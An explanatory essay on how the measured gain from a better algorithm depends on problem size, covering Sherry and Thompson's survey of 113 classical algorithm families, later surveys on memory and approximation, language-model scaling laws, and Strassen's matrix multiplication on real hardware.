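# How algorithmic gains depend on problem size, in classical computing and machine learning

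## How an algorithmic gain is measured, and where size enters

An algorithm is a procedure that solves a problem through a series of elementary steps, each exact enough for a machine to carry out. Most problems have several algorithms. For example, one can sort a list of names by repeatedly picking the alphabetically first name from those that remain. One can also halve the list repeatedly until only single names remain, then merge the pieces back together in order. The merging method takes far fewer steps on a long list. The algorithms that solve the same problem make up an algorithm family, and a family improves when somebody finds a member that needs fewer steps.

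How much a new algorithm improves on an old one often depends on the size of the problem. The same discovery can mean a gain of a factor of three for one user and several million for another. This complicates any statement about how fast algorithms have progressed or about headroom, the improvement still possible between the best known algorithm and the best possible one. Computer scientists have long faced this difficulty, and it has come up again in AI, where researchers try to measure how much methods for training language models have improved.

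### Counting steps

The input size of a problem, which textbooks write as n, is the amount of data that goes in. When sorting names, n is the number of names. For an N by N matrix (a square table of numbers), n is the number of entries, N². *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a survey of 113 algorithm families, uses this convention. Schoolbook multiplication of two such matrices takes about N³ steps, which is n^1.5 in the survey's notation.

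The searching method looks at n names to find the first, n − 1 to find the second, and so on down to one. The total is 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 for the list of 1,000 file names in Sherry and Thompson's example. The n² term accounts for 500,000 of those steps and the n term for only 500, and the n term matters even less on longer lists. Computer scientists therefore drop the n term, along with the leading constant 0.5, and write the result as O(n²). This is the algorithm's asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with n, ignoring constant factors. Strictly, O(n²) means that, for some constant C, the number of steps stays below C × n² once n is large enough.

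The merging method has complexity O(n log n). The list can be halved log n times before only single names remain, about 10 times for a thousand names and about 20 for a million, and merging the pieces at each level takes roughly n steps. Some algorithms finish early on favorable inputs, such as a list that is already nearly in order. Sherry and Thompson use the worst case, so they do not need to assume anything about the data.

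The basic measure of an algorithmic gain is the number of steps the old algorithm takes at size n divided by the number the new one takes at the same size. If the old algorithm takes n² steps and the new one takes n log n, the gain is n / log n.

| Names to sort (n) | Steps at n² | Steps at n log n | Gain (old ÷ new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
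| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million |

Both algorithms are the same in every row. The gain from merging instead of searching is a function of n, so any figure for it must specify n.

Leading constants also affect the gain. Suppose the searching method takes 0.5n² steps and the merging method, which has more bookkeeping, takes 4n log n. Every gain in the table then shrinks by a factor of eight. For ten names the merging method now takes 133 steps against 50 for searching, and it takes fewer steps only above about 44 names, the crossover size for this pair. At a million names the gain is still about 6,300. The constants change the size at which the merging method becomes better, but the gain still rises 500-fold between a thousand names and a million, as it did before.

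If an improvement changes only the constant, the gain is the same at every size. Halving the 0.5, for example, makes the searching method twice as fast whether the list has ten names or a billion. Such a gain is scale-invariant, and one measurement at any size is enough to establish it. A gain that changes with size is scale-dependent, and a single measurement of it applies only to the size tested.

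### A fixed problem or a fixed budget

Dividing the old method's step count by the new method's at the same n measures how much faster a given job becomes. A user with a fixed amount of computer time may care more about how much larger a job now fits into it. With a trillion steps, the n² method sorts a million names and the n log n method sorts about 28.8 billion, a list roughly 29,000 times as long. This gain is smaller than the fixed-size gain at a million names, which was 50,000.

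A third measure of the gain in this example is much larger. Sorting the 28.8 billion names with the old method would take about 8 × 10²⁰ steps, so the gain on the list the user now sorts is about 830 million. Whether to credit the new algorithm with all of that is debatable, since nobody would have attempted such a list with the old one. But 50,000 and 830 million are both correct ratios of old steps to new steps, for the same two algorithms and the same budget. The first is for the list the user sorted before the discovery and the second for the one sorted after it.

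Fixing the time budget also shows how little a faster machine helps an algorithm that scales poorly. OpenDSA's online textbook *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures* gives the example of a new computer ten times faster than the old one. If running time grows in proportion to n, the new machine sorts 100,000 records in the time the old one needed for 10,000. If it grows with n², the new machine sorts only about 31,600, because the square root of ten is about 3.16. In the tables in Adelphi University's *Growth Rates*, a processor a hundred times faster raises the largest problem an n² algorithm can solve in one second from 31,623 to 316,227. Switching to an n log n algorithm on the slower processor raises it to about 40 million.

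For algorithms whose steps grow exponentially, the two measures can give very different results. Sherry and Thompson consider an improvement from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ. At n = 1 billion the ratio is 2 to the power of a billion, a number with some 300 million digits, but the improvement is worthless because no computer could finish either calculation. With a fixed budget of a trillion steps, the gain is far more modest, from n = 19 with the old algorithm to n = 39 with the new one. Sherry and Thompson treat such cases as no effective improvement. For all other cases they use the fixed-size ratio, because measuring how much larger the problem could become would require them to assume a particular amount of computing power. That is a reasonable choice for a survey, though it leaves out the benefit to the many users who give a better algorithm more data.

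### From input size to training compute

A language model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The loss measures prediction error as the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly six per parameter per token of training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

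As developers spend more compute, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve. A formula that researchers fit to this curve is a scaling law. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write it as

L(C) = E + A × (C / C₀)^−γ

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a reference amount of compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. What remains above it, L − E, is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent γ sets how fast the reducible loss falls, and A sets its overall level, much as a leading constant does. The exponents are small: with γ = 0.1, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss.

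Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it along with the rest of the curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use 1.9 for their collection of web text and list earlier estimates of 1.68 to 2.01 on various datasets. They report that other plausible values change their exponents only slightly. But their models were small, with losses well above E. An error of 0.1 in E would matter much more for a large model whose loss is close to E.

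In machine learning, the counterpart of the ratio of steps is the compute-equivalent gain. In a simple case from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a model needs three times as much compute with the old method as with the new one to reach the same loss, so the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f of compute, such that for every C, a model trained with the new method and compute C / f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old method and compute C. Most publications report a single multiplier, which is the value of f at one chosen C.

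On a graph of reducible loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each scaling law is a straight line with slope −γ. The horizontal distance between the old and new methods' lines at a given loss shows the compute-equivalent gain, because equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal factors. One multiplier describes the gain at every scale if the lines are parallel, but if their slopes differ, the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

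Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.08 and a reducible loss of 4.0 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Two new methods are each twice as efficient at that point. The first has the same exponent, so its line runs parallel to the old method's. The second has an exponent of 0.10, so its line is steeper.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Reducible loss reached | Compute with the parallel method | Gain | Compute with the steeper method | Gain |
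|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 4.0 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.6 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.63 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 5 × 10²² | 200 |

An experiment at 10¹⁵ FLOP could not tell the two new methods apart. In general, the gain grows as C to the power 1 − γ(old)/γ(new), so modest differences in the exponent γ produce very large factors over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Forethought's hypothetical scale-dependent method has a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵, which requires the old exponent to be only 27% smaller than the new one.

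Both patterns occur in practice. Chen and colleagues compared variants of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. A version with more layers for its width had a constant gain of about 1.08 over the standard design. Another version, which among other changes becomes deeper partway through training by copying some of its layers, had a gain that rose from 1.30 to 1.55. These gains are small, the range is narrow, and slopes are hard to measure reliably. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their variants with the standard design's settings, its advantage in slope disappeared. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger difference in slope between the Transformer and the type of network that came before it.

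The same distinction applies when researchers measure benchmark performance instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a system's capability as k × log(training compute) + b. A method that raises b reduces the compute needed for a given capability by the same factor at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵, while a method that raises k reduces it by a factor that grows with scale. The published estimates assume that only b changes, because the available data were too limited to test whether k does too.

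For machine learning, the choice between a fixed job and a fixed budget becomes a choice between a fixed loss and a fixed amount of compute. At the loss the old method reaches with 10²⁵ FLOP, the steeper method in the table has a gain of 200. But a developer who adopts the steeper method will probably still use 10²⁵ FLOP and get a better model, with a reducible loss of 0.37 instead of 0.63. The old method would need about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match that, so the gain at the new model's loss is about 750. The parallel method has a gain of 2 at either loss. The choice of starting budget matters only when the slopes differ, and papers do not always make clear which method's budget their multipliers start from.

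Despite these similarities, "size" means different things in the two fields. In classical computing, a larger n is a different task, so a user sorting a thousand names has no use for a gain at a billion. Each task also has a definite end, because Sherry and Thompson include only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. In model training, the task at every scale is to predict the next token of the same kind of text. A larger scale means more compute and a lower loss on that task, and the developer chooses the scale based on the model's value and the budget.

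An old training method may level off at some loss and improve no further, whatever the budget. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain is then undefined below that loss, because the old method would need infinite compute to match the new one. This problem does not arise in sorting, where the searching method will sort a list of any length given enough time, so the ratio of steps always exists.

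## A survey of 113 classical problems at three input sizes

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US President wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from one kind of program, linear solvers, and nobody knew whether other kinds had improved as much. To find out, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the history of the problems that computer science textbooks treat as important. They compared the gains from algorithms with those from hardware at three input sizes, and the results varied considerably with size.

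### The sample and the formulas

The survey covers 11 subfields, among them cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics, chosen because most of 20 leading computer science programs taught them. Its algorithm families come from the chapters, subheadings and indexes of 57 textbooks, one per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, except that some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades. To exclude classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the survey includes a family only if at least one research paper directly addressed its problem. This left 113 families, whose histories were reconstructed from more than 1,137 research papers.

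A family has eight algorithms on average, but Sherry and Thompson count an improvement only when a new algorithm lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. This has happened an average of 1.44 times per family since its first algorithm. They exclude approximate and quantum algorithms, as well as methods that spread the same work over more processors or save memory without saving steps.

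This rule excludes scale-invariant gains, such as a halved leading constant, so every gain in the survey is scale-dependent by definition and gets larger as n rises. The data could show only how many families had such a gain and how large it was at sizes people might use.

To compare families of different ages, they turn the gain from the first algorithm to the latest into a yearly rate:

yearly rate = (steps of the first algorithm ÷ steps of the latest)^(1/t) − 1

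where t is a number of years. It works like compound interest. Take the earlier sorting example, n² to n log n, with t set at 79, the years from 1940 to 2019. The gain of 100 at n = 1,000 becomes 6% a year, because the 79th root of 100 is 1.06. The gain of 50,000 at a million becomes about 15%.

The hardware comparison uses SPECInt, a standard set of programs for timing processors, with results from 1978 to 2017. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey, Sherry and Thompson put the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or roughly 32% a year. They could calculate rates of algorithmic improvement for 110 of the 113 families. In the other three, the formulas for the early and late algorithms were too different to compare.

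| Input size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly rate | Yearly rate of the n² to n log n example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 25% |

With a thousand items, fewer than one family in five improved faster than hardware. With a billion, more than two in five did, but the median family still trailed. The median family overtook hardware only at about 1.06 trillion items, which would fill more than eight terabytes as eight-byte numbers. A square matrix with that many entries has about a million rows.

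Public accounts have tended to quote the results for large problems. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), MIT's news story about the survey, included the 43% figure but not the 18%. In the same story, Thompson said that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware as problems grow to billions or trillions of data points. The survey's median supports this for trillions, but at a billion, 57% of the families had still improved more slowly than hardware.

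A single problem can reach the threshold much sooner. One example is the three-dimensional Poisson equation, which physicists use to calculate gravitational and electric fields on a grid of points. According to *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016), the gains from better algorithms for this equation exceed those from Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) on any grid finer than 64 × 64 × 64, or about 262,000 points. Moore's law delivered 24 doublings over the same period, a factor of about 16 million, and the algorithms' lead over that factor grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

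### Two families worked through

The maximum-subarray problem asks which stretch of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −8, 2, the answer is 4, −1, 6, which adds up to 9. The statistician Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 as a simplified version of one in image analysis. Within a few years, researchers had found algorithms for it with four different time complexities.

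The brute-force method adds up every stretch of the list from scratch. There are about n² stretches with up to n numbers in each, so this takes about n³ steps. Keeping a running total reduces this to about n² steps, because the sum of items 1 to 6 takes only one more addition once the sum of items 1 to 5 is known. Michael Shamos's method cuts the list in half. The best stretch lies in the left half, in the right half or across the cut, and finding the best one across the cut takes about n steps. Repeating this within each half brings the total to about n log n steps.

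Joseph Kadane's method reads the list once, keeping a running total and starting again whenever the total falls below zero. It can do this because cutting a negative part off the start of a stretch always increases the stretch's sum. In the example the running total goes 3, −2, then (starting again) 4, 3, 9, 1, 3. The answer is the largest running total, 9, and the method takes n steps.

| Method and year in the survey | Steps | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | Time for n = 1 million at a billion steps a second |
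|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 1977 | n³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander, 1977 | n² | 1 million | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| Shamos, 1978 | n log n | 10,000 | 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane, 1982 | n | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |

The total gain from the first method to the last is a factor of a million at n = 1,000 and a trillion at n = 1 million, but the individual steps depend on size to very different degrees. Grenander's improvement gives a factor of 1,000 at the smaller size and a million at the larger, and Shamos's gives 100 and then 50,000. Kadane's gives only 10 and then 20, because it removes just the factor log n. A user with a thousand numbers would hardly have noticed the improvements after Grenander's, since even brute force finishes in a second at that size.

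The sequence also shows that progress is uneven. This family improved three times in five years and then not at all, because any method must read the whole list to find the answer. The survey's online database, on Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray* page, lists a 1995 parallel method that takes only log n time, but it does not count because it uses many processors.

Nearest-neighbor search finds which of n stored points is closest to a new one. A recommendation system might use it to find the customer most similar to a given customer. Sherry and Thompson give the gain for this problem as 15 for 100 points and about 4 million for 100 million points. The gain is n / log n because checking every point takes n steps, while narrowing the search takes log n steps.

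That ratio leaves out the work of organizing the points beforehand. Algorithm Wiki's *K-d Tree* entry gives the amount of work for the k-d tree, a well-known 1975 method that divides space into nested boxes so that a search can skip most of them. Building the tree takes about n log n steps, which for 100 million points is as much work as 27 complete scans. Scanning is therefore faster for one or two queries, and the gain of 4 million applies only when someone searches the same points many times.

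### Families that size does not affect

Sherry and Thompson found that the yearly rates fall into two large clusters, with fewer in between. Just under half of the families show little or no improvement, even at a billion items. Researchers may have neglected some of these problems. For others, the first textbook algorithm may already have been the best possible, and a follow-up survey of lower bounds by Emily Liu found that many families now have a best possible algorithm. Still others remain too hard to solve at these sizes by any method. About a fifth of all families had a complexity of n log n or better from the start, which left little room for improvement.

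At the other end, 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these families began with an exponential-time algorithm and later got a polynomial-time one, whose steps grow as n², n³ or another fixed power of n. One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges items to keep the average lookup as short as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth published a method that takes n³ steps, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes n log n.

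Problem size barely affects how such a family compares with hardware. At n = 1,000, the smallest size in the survey, going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ is a gain of about 10²⁹². Spread over 79 years, that is a 5,000-fold improvement every year, far faster than any processor has improved. The number has little meaning as a speed-up, because nobody could ever have run the old algorithm on a thousand items, and the new algorithm made the problem solvable at that size.

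The rise from 18% to 43%, about 27 of the 110 families, therefore comes from the families in between. In these, a better polynomial algorithm or a logarithmic one replaced an earlier polynomial one, and the gain is modest on small inputs and large on big ones. For the other 80 or so, the comparison with hardware has the same result at a thousand items as at a billion.

### Constants, intractable problems and dates

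All these figures ignore leading constants, so the survey would overstate progress if new algorithms usually had larger constants than the ones they replaced. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps. Only 11% of the research papers reported a count, so the two researchers worked through the pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) in the original publications. Counting sort, for example, has a complexity of O(n), but its pseudocode contains four loops over the data and so takes 4n steps. They obtained counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families.

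At n = 1 million, including constants barely changed the gains. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, whose gains are too large to plot, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

This is good evidence for the families they could check. They acknowledge that the remaining 35% may be different, because complicated algorithms are more likely to have large constants and are also harder to count. Their example is fast matrix multiplication, whose best methods on paper have constants too large for practical use. The check also covers only one size, and constants matter most for small inputs. If the new algorithm in the n² to n log n example had a constant eight times as large as the old one's, the yearly rate would fall from 25% to 21% at a billion items and from 6% to about 3% at a thousand. If constants have grown in the unchecked families, the survey overstates the gains,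 especially at n = 1,000, and the real effect of size is larger than reported.

The survey counts a move from one exponential or factorial algorithm to another as no improvement, which makes sense only at large sizes. For small inputs, such a change can be very valuable. Going from n! steps to 2ⁿ at n = 20 cuts the work from 2.4 × 10¹⁸ steps to about a million, or from 77 years to a thousandth of a second on a machine that does a billion steps a second. Planners who route a van around 20 addresses work at that size. The smallest size in the survey is a thousand, so these gains never appear in it.

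In practice the rule applies only to exponential and factorial algorithms, although some polynomial ones are also too slow to run on a billion items. An improvement from n^2.9 to n^2.8, one of the survey's examples of progress, cuts the number of steps by a factor of eight at that size. The better algorithm would still need about 1.6 × 10²⁵ steps, which would take some 500 million years at a billion steps a second. Some of the improvement at a billion items may therefore be unusable.

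Annual rates of improvement also depend on the starting year. Some families go back to ancient Greece, and averaging their gains over more than two thousand years would push their annual rates toward zero. Sherry and Thompson therefore count from 1940 for any family older than that. This still favors young families. A 50,000-fold gain works out to 15% a year for a family that dates from 1940 or before and about 25% for one that began in 1970. Neither family would count as having beaten hardware, even though that gain equals the whole hardware gain since 1978.

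Their formula does not define the end year of the period over which improvement is averaged. For maximum subarray at n = 1,000, averaging from 1977 to 2019 gives 39% a year. Ending at the last improvement, in 1982, gives nearly 1,500% a year, enough to move the family into the fastest cluster. Their remark that a family stays "eligible for improvement" in the years after 1940 suggests that the period continues past the last improvement.

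Dates of discovery are uncertain. Kadane (2023), in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem*, recalls proposing his method in a seminar in the late 1970s, on the day Shamos presented the n log n version. Shamos's colleague Jon Bentley wrote the method up about five years later, in a slightly different form from what Kadane had intended. This error in the date does not affect the rate of improvement if the rate is measured up to the present.

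Research papers most often report worst-case complexity, which can hide gains that users experience. Algorithm Wiki lists a worst-case search time of O(n) for the k-d tree, the same as for checking every point, so the survey counts it as no improvement. IEEE's *Nearest neighbor searches* gives an expected time of O(log n) when the points are spread evenly. This advantage fades once each point has more than about 20 to 30 coordinates, as the search comes closer to checking every point. The gain therefore depends on the number of points, how they are spread and how many coordinates each one has, but worst-case analysis shows no gain at all. Kadane recalls that he and his colleagues ran their seminar partly because worst-case analysis seemed too pessimistic.

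The list of families has surprisingly little effect on the results. The draft had 128 families instead of 113, and it measured the size of a matrix problem by the number of rows instead of the number of entries, so n = 1 million meant a matrix with a trillion entries. Sherry and Thompson still found that 17%, 30% and 45% of families beat hardware at the three sizes, with the same medians as in the final version. The median family overtook hardware at 1.23 trillion items in the draft and 1.06 trillion in the final version.

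### Memory and approximation

Two later surveys from the same group measure progress differently. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) applies the yearly-rate formula, at the same three sizes, to the working memory an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. It covers a slightly longer list of 118 families and more than 800 algorithms. In nearly 80% of the families, memory use has not improved since the first algorithm. There was less to gain, since for 84% of the families the most memory-efficient algorithm needs working memory that grows no faster than n. Researchers also focused less on memory, and only 14% of the publications that introduced an algorithm analyzed its memory use.

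The rate of hardware improvement is much easier to beat here. Rome and colleagues estimate that access to a computer's main memory has sped up by only about 3% a year since 2000. The algorithm families that improved beat this rate at every input size tested. For example, cutting working memory from n words to a small constant number over 79 years is an improvement of 9% a year even at n = 1,000.

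Memory can also limit the input sizes at which gains in speed are usable. In 12% of the families, even the algorithm that uses the least memory needs an amount that grows at least as fast as n². With eight-byte words, such an algorithm fills 32 gigabytes at n = 64,000. At a billion items it would need eight million terabytes, so a speed-up calculated for that size can't be used in practice.

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) covers approximate algorithms, which the first survey excluded. These algorithms accept a small error in return for speed. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, finding the shortest route through one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm that takes n³ steps for n stops guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

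For each of 118 problems, they compared the best approximate algorithm with the best exact one at three input sizes (n = 1,000, a million and a billion) and four levels of permitted error, from 0.1 to no limit. Between 85% and 90% of the problems showed no noticeable speed-up in any of the 12 combinations. Only 28 problems had a usable approximate algorithm. Another 60 had no known approximate algorithm, often because the question has a yes-or-no answer, which can't be approximated. The approximate algorithms for the remaining 30 lacked a proven running time or error, or solved a different version of the problem.

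Li and colleagues sorted the problems into categories by yearly rate. As the input or the permitted error grew, only about 10% of the problems changed category, and no category gained or lost more than 5% of them. Most of the changes happened when the input grew from a thousand to a million items, or when the permitted error rose from 2 to 10.

This qualifies the main finding of the first survey, because the gain within a family can depend heavily on size while the distribution of gains across families barely changes. Problems without a useful approximation have no gain that could grow with size, and problems that go from exponential to polynomial time have enormous gains at every size, so they stay in the top category, which has no upper limit. Only problems with gains in between can change category, and Li and colleagues found few of those.

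The gain is moderate for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. For V points, practical exact methods take about V³ steps, while an approximate method that may overstate each path by up to two links takes about V^2.5 × √(log V). The approximate method reduces the number of steps tenfold for a thousand points and about 220-fold for a million.

The two surveys measure slightly different things. Sherry and Thompson compared a family's first algorithm with its latest and counted how many families improved faster than hardware. Li and colleagues started from the best exact algorithm, which already includes decades of progress, so there was less improvement left for problem size to magnify. Their 10% is also a share of all 118 problems, 90 of which have no usable approximate algorithm and so cannot change category. The dozen or so that did change must have come from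 the other 28, so size or permitted error mattered for roughly two in five of the problems where approximation was an option.

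## Fast matrix multiplication and the size at which it starts to pay

Sherry and Thompson give matrix multiplication as their example of an algorithm family in which leading constants may make asymptotic improvements misleading. Its asymptotic complexity has fallen many times since 1969, but most of those improvements are useless for any matrix that fits in a computer. Researchers usually state the problem size as N, the number of rows, rather than the number of entries.

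### Seven products in place of eight

The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product C = AB by multiplying a row of A and a column of B entry by entry and adding the results. For N × N matrices, each of the N² entries of C takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions, which makes 2N³ − N² operations in all. The same rule works on blocks. If each matrix is cut into quarters, the top-left quarter of C is A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁, and the other three have similar formulas. This takes eight multiplications of half-size blocks and four additions of blocks, which add up to the same total of 2N³ − N² operations.

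In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published formulas that need only seven block multiplications:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The quarters of the answer are then C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄ and C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. In M₃ + M₅, for example, the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel and leave A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, the schoolbook formula for C₁₂. The order of factors matters in matrix multiplication, but every product here keeps its A on the left, so the formulas hold for blocks as well as for single numbers.

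Strassen's method multiplies two matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it needs 18 block additions instead of four. Since multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, this reduces the total work if the blocks are large enough. Each of the seven products is also a matrix multiplication, so the same formulas apply to it. After log₂N halvings the blocks are single numbers, and the method has used 7^(log₂N), or about N^2.807, multiplications instead of N³.

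### The crossover on paper

With one level of Strassen's method and schoolbook multiplication for the seven half-size products, the number of operations is

7 × [2(N/2)³ − (N/2)²] + 18 × (N/2)² = 1.75N³ + 2.75N²

This count is smaller than 2N³ − N² when 0.25N³ exceeds 3.75N², which means N must be above 15. N also has to be even, so the smallest size with a saving is N = 16, which takes 7,872 operations instead of 7,936.

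If the recursion continues down to single numbers, the operation count is F(N) = 7F(N/2) + 18(N/2)², with F(1) = 1 because multiplying two numbers takes one operation. For N a power of two, the solution is 7^(log₂N + 1) − 6N², or about 7N^2.807 − 6N². The leading constant is 7, compared with 2 for the schoolbook method, so the recursive method uses fewer operations only when N is large.

| N | Schoolbook | One level | Recursion down to single numbers | Recursion down to 8 × 8 blocks |
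|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 960 | 1,072 | 2,017 | 960 |
| 16 | 7,936 | 7,872 | 15,271 | 7,872 |
| 512 | 268 million | 236 million | 281 million | 157 million |
| 1,024 | 2.15 billion | 1.88 billion | 1.97 billion | 1.10 billion |
| 16,384 | 8.80 trillion | 7.70 trillion | 4.75 trillion | 2.66 trillion |

Full recursion uses about 5% more operations than the schoolbook method at N = 512 and about 8% fewer at N = 1,024. It is inefficient on small blocks, using 25 operations on a 2 × 2 problem that the schoolbook method does in 12. The method in the last column avoids this by switching to the schoolbook method once the blocks are smaller than 16 × 16, which lowers the leading constant from 7 to about 3.9 without changing the exponent. At N = 512, it uses fewer operations than the schoolbook method by a factor of 1.7.

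### The crossover on real machines

No practical program switches to Strassen's algorithm at N = 16. Huang, Smith and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier implementations in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS* and put the usual crossover at about N = 2,000 on a single core of an ordinary processor. Their own version lowered it to about 500 on one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2680 v2. Dayton and Baker (2026) timed a new variant in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, using an Apple M2 laptop chip and 256 sizes from N = 64 to N = 16,384.

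| Implementation | Hardware | Approximate crossover (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count, one level | none | 16 |
| Implementations before 2016 | one x86 core | 2,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | one Xeon core | 500 |
| Dayton and Baker, one level | one thread, Apple M2 | 500 |
| Dayton and Baker, two levels | one thread, Apple M2 | 750 |
| Dayton and Baker, three levels | one thread, Apple M2 | 2,500 |

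A small part of the gap comes from how processors do arithmetic. Modern cores can multiply and add in a single instruction, which the schoolbook method uses throughout. An addition alone uses only half of that instruction's capacity. Huang and colleagues therefore count each extra addition as two operations, which raises the theoretical crossover size from 16 to 44.

Most of the rest is memory traffic. A processor works on numbers in its cache, a small, fast store on the chip, and has to fetch everything else from the much slower main memory. By Huang and colleagues' figures for their Xeon, a core takes about as long to move one number as to do 15 arithmetic operations. A tuned schoolbook program avoids most of this delay by cutting the matrices into pieces that fit in the cache and using each number many times before dropping it. Strassen's extra additions use each number once, and in a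 straightforward one-level implementation they move about 18.5N² numbers, which takes as long as about 280N² operations. Doing fewer multiplications saves only 0.25N³ operations, so on this model the method becomes faster than the schoolbook one at around N = 1,200.

Huang and colleagues kept Strassen's formulas but avoided making separate trips to memory for the additions. Conventional programs already copy each block into a compact buffer before multiplying it, and their method adds the blocks together during that copy. It also adds each finished piece of a product directly to the quarters of C that need it. Memory traffic increases again when several cores share one memory, and they found a smaller advantage on five and ten cores than on one.

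The measured gain from a fast algorithm depends as much on the code it is compared with as on the algorithm itself. On a 61-core Intel accelerator, a Strassen code built from the conventional library BLIS clearly beat BLIS. But Intel had improved its own library in the meantime, so beating BLIS no longer showed that Strassen's method was faster than the best conventional code.

Memory also limits how far the gain continues as matrices grow. Dayton and Baker found that the ordinary version of Strassen's method, which stores all its intermediate products, used nearly 13 times as much memory as the conventional routine when run with three levels. At N = 16,384 that would be about 28 gigabytes, and the machine had 16. The ordinary two-level version took about 80% of the conventional running time at moderate sizes, but its advantage shrank as the matrices grew, and the three-level version slowed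 down drastically. They attribute this to full caches. Whatever the cause, the gain shrank with size over a range where it should have grown according to the operation count.

Their own variant applies the formulas again to only four of the seven products at each level, which keeps the memory at 2.25 times the conventional amount however many levels there are. But this loses the lower exponent, so the running time still grows as N³ and can never fall below 75% of the schoolbook method's. With three levels, it was 80%, a speedup of 1.25.

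Something similar is true of nearly all practical uses of Strassen's method. *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2016) observes that programs use only a few levels, because the extra additions and data movement soon cancel the saving. Each level cuts the number of multiplications by an eighth, so the speedup is at most 1.14× with one level, 1.31× with two and 1.49× with three. With the number of levels fixed, the gain is practically scale-invariant once N is large enough for the overheads to fade, although the algorithm is known for a gain that grows with N.

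Rounding error is another reason to stop the recursion early. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Suppose the entries of A₁₁ are around 1 and those of A₂₂ around 10¹⁷. Strassen's first product starts with A₁₁ + A₂₂, and rounding loses the entries of A₁₁ in that sum. The schoolbook method never adds those two blocks. Real matrices are seldom this lopsided, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from a few levels of recursion as modest. But the loss grows with each level, especially beyond two.

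### Record exponents and galactic algorithms

Strassen's exponent of 2.807 was soon beaten. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached about 2.376, and later improvements have refined the same approach. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lists the latest exponents as 2.371866 in 2023, 2.371552 in 2024, 2.371339 in 2025 and its own 2.371177. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer has N² entries to write down.

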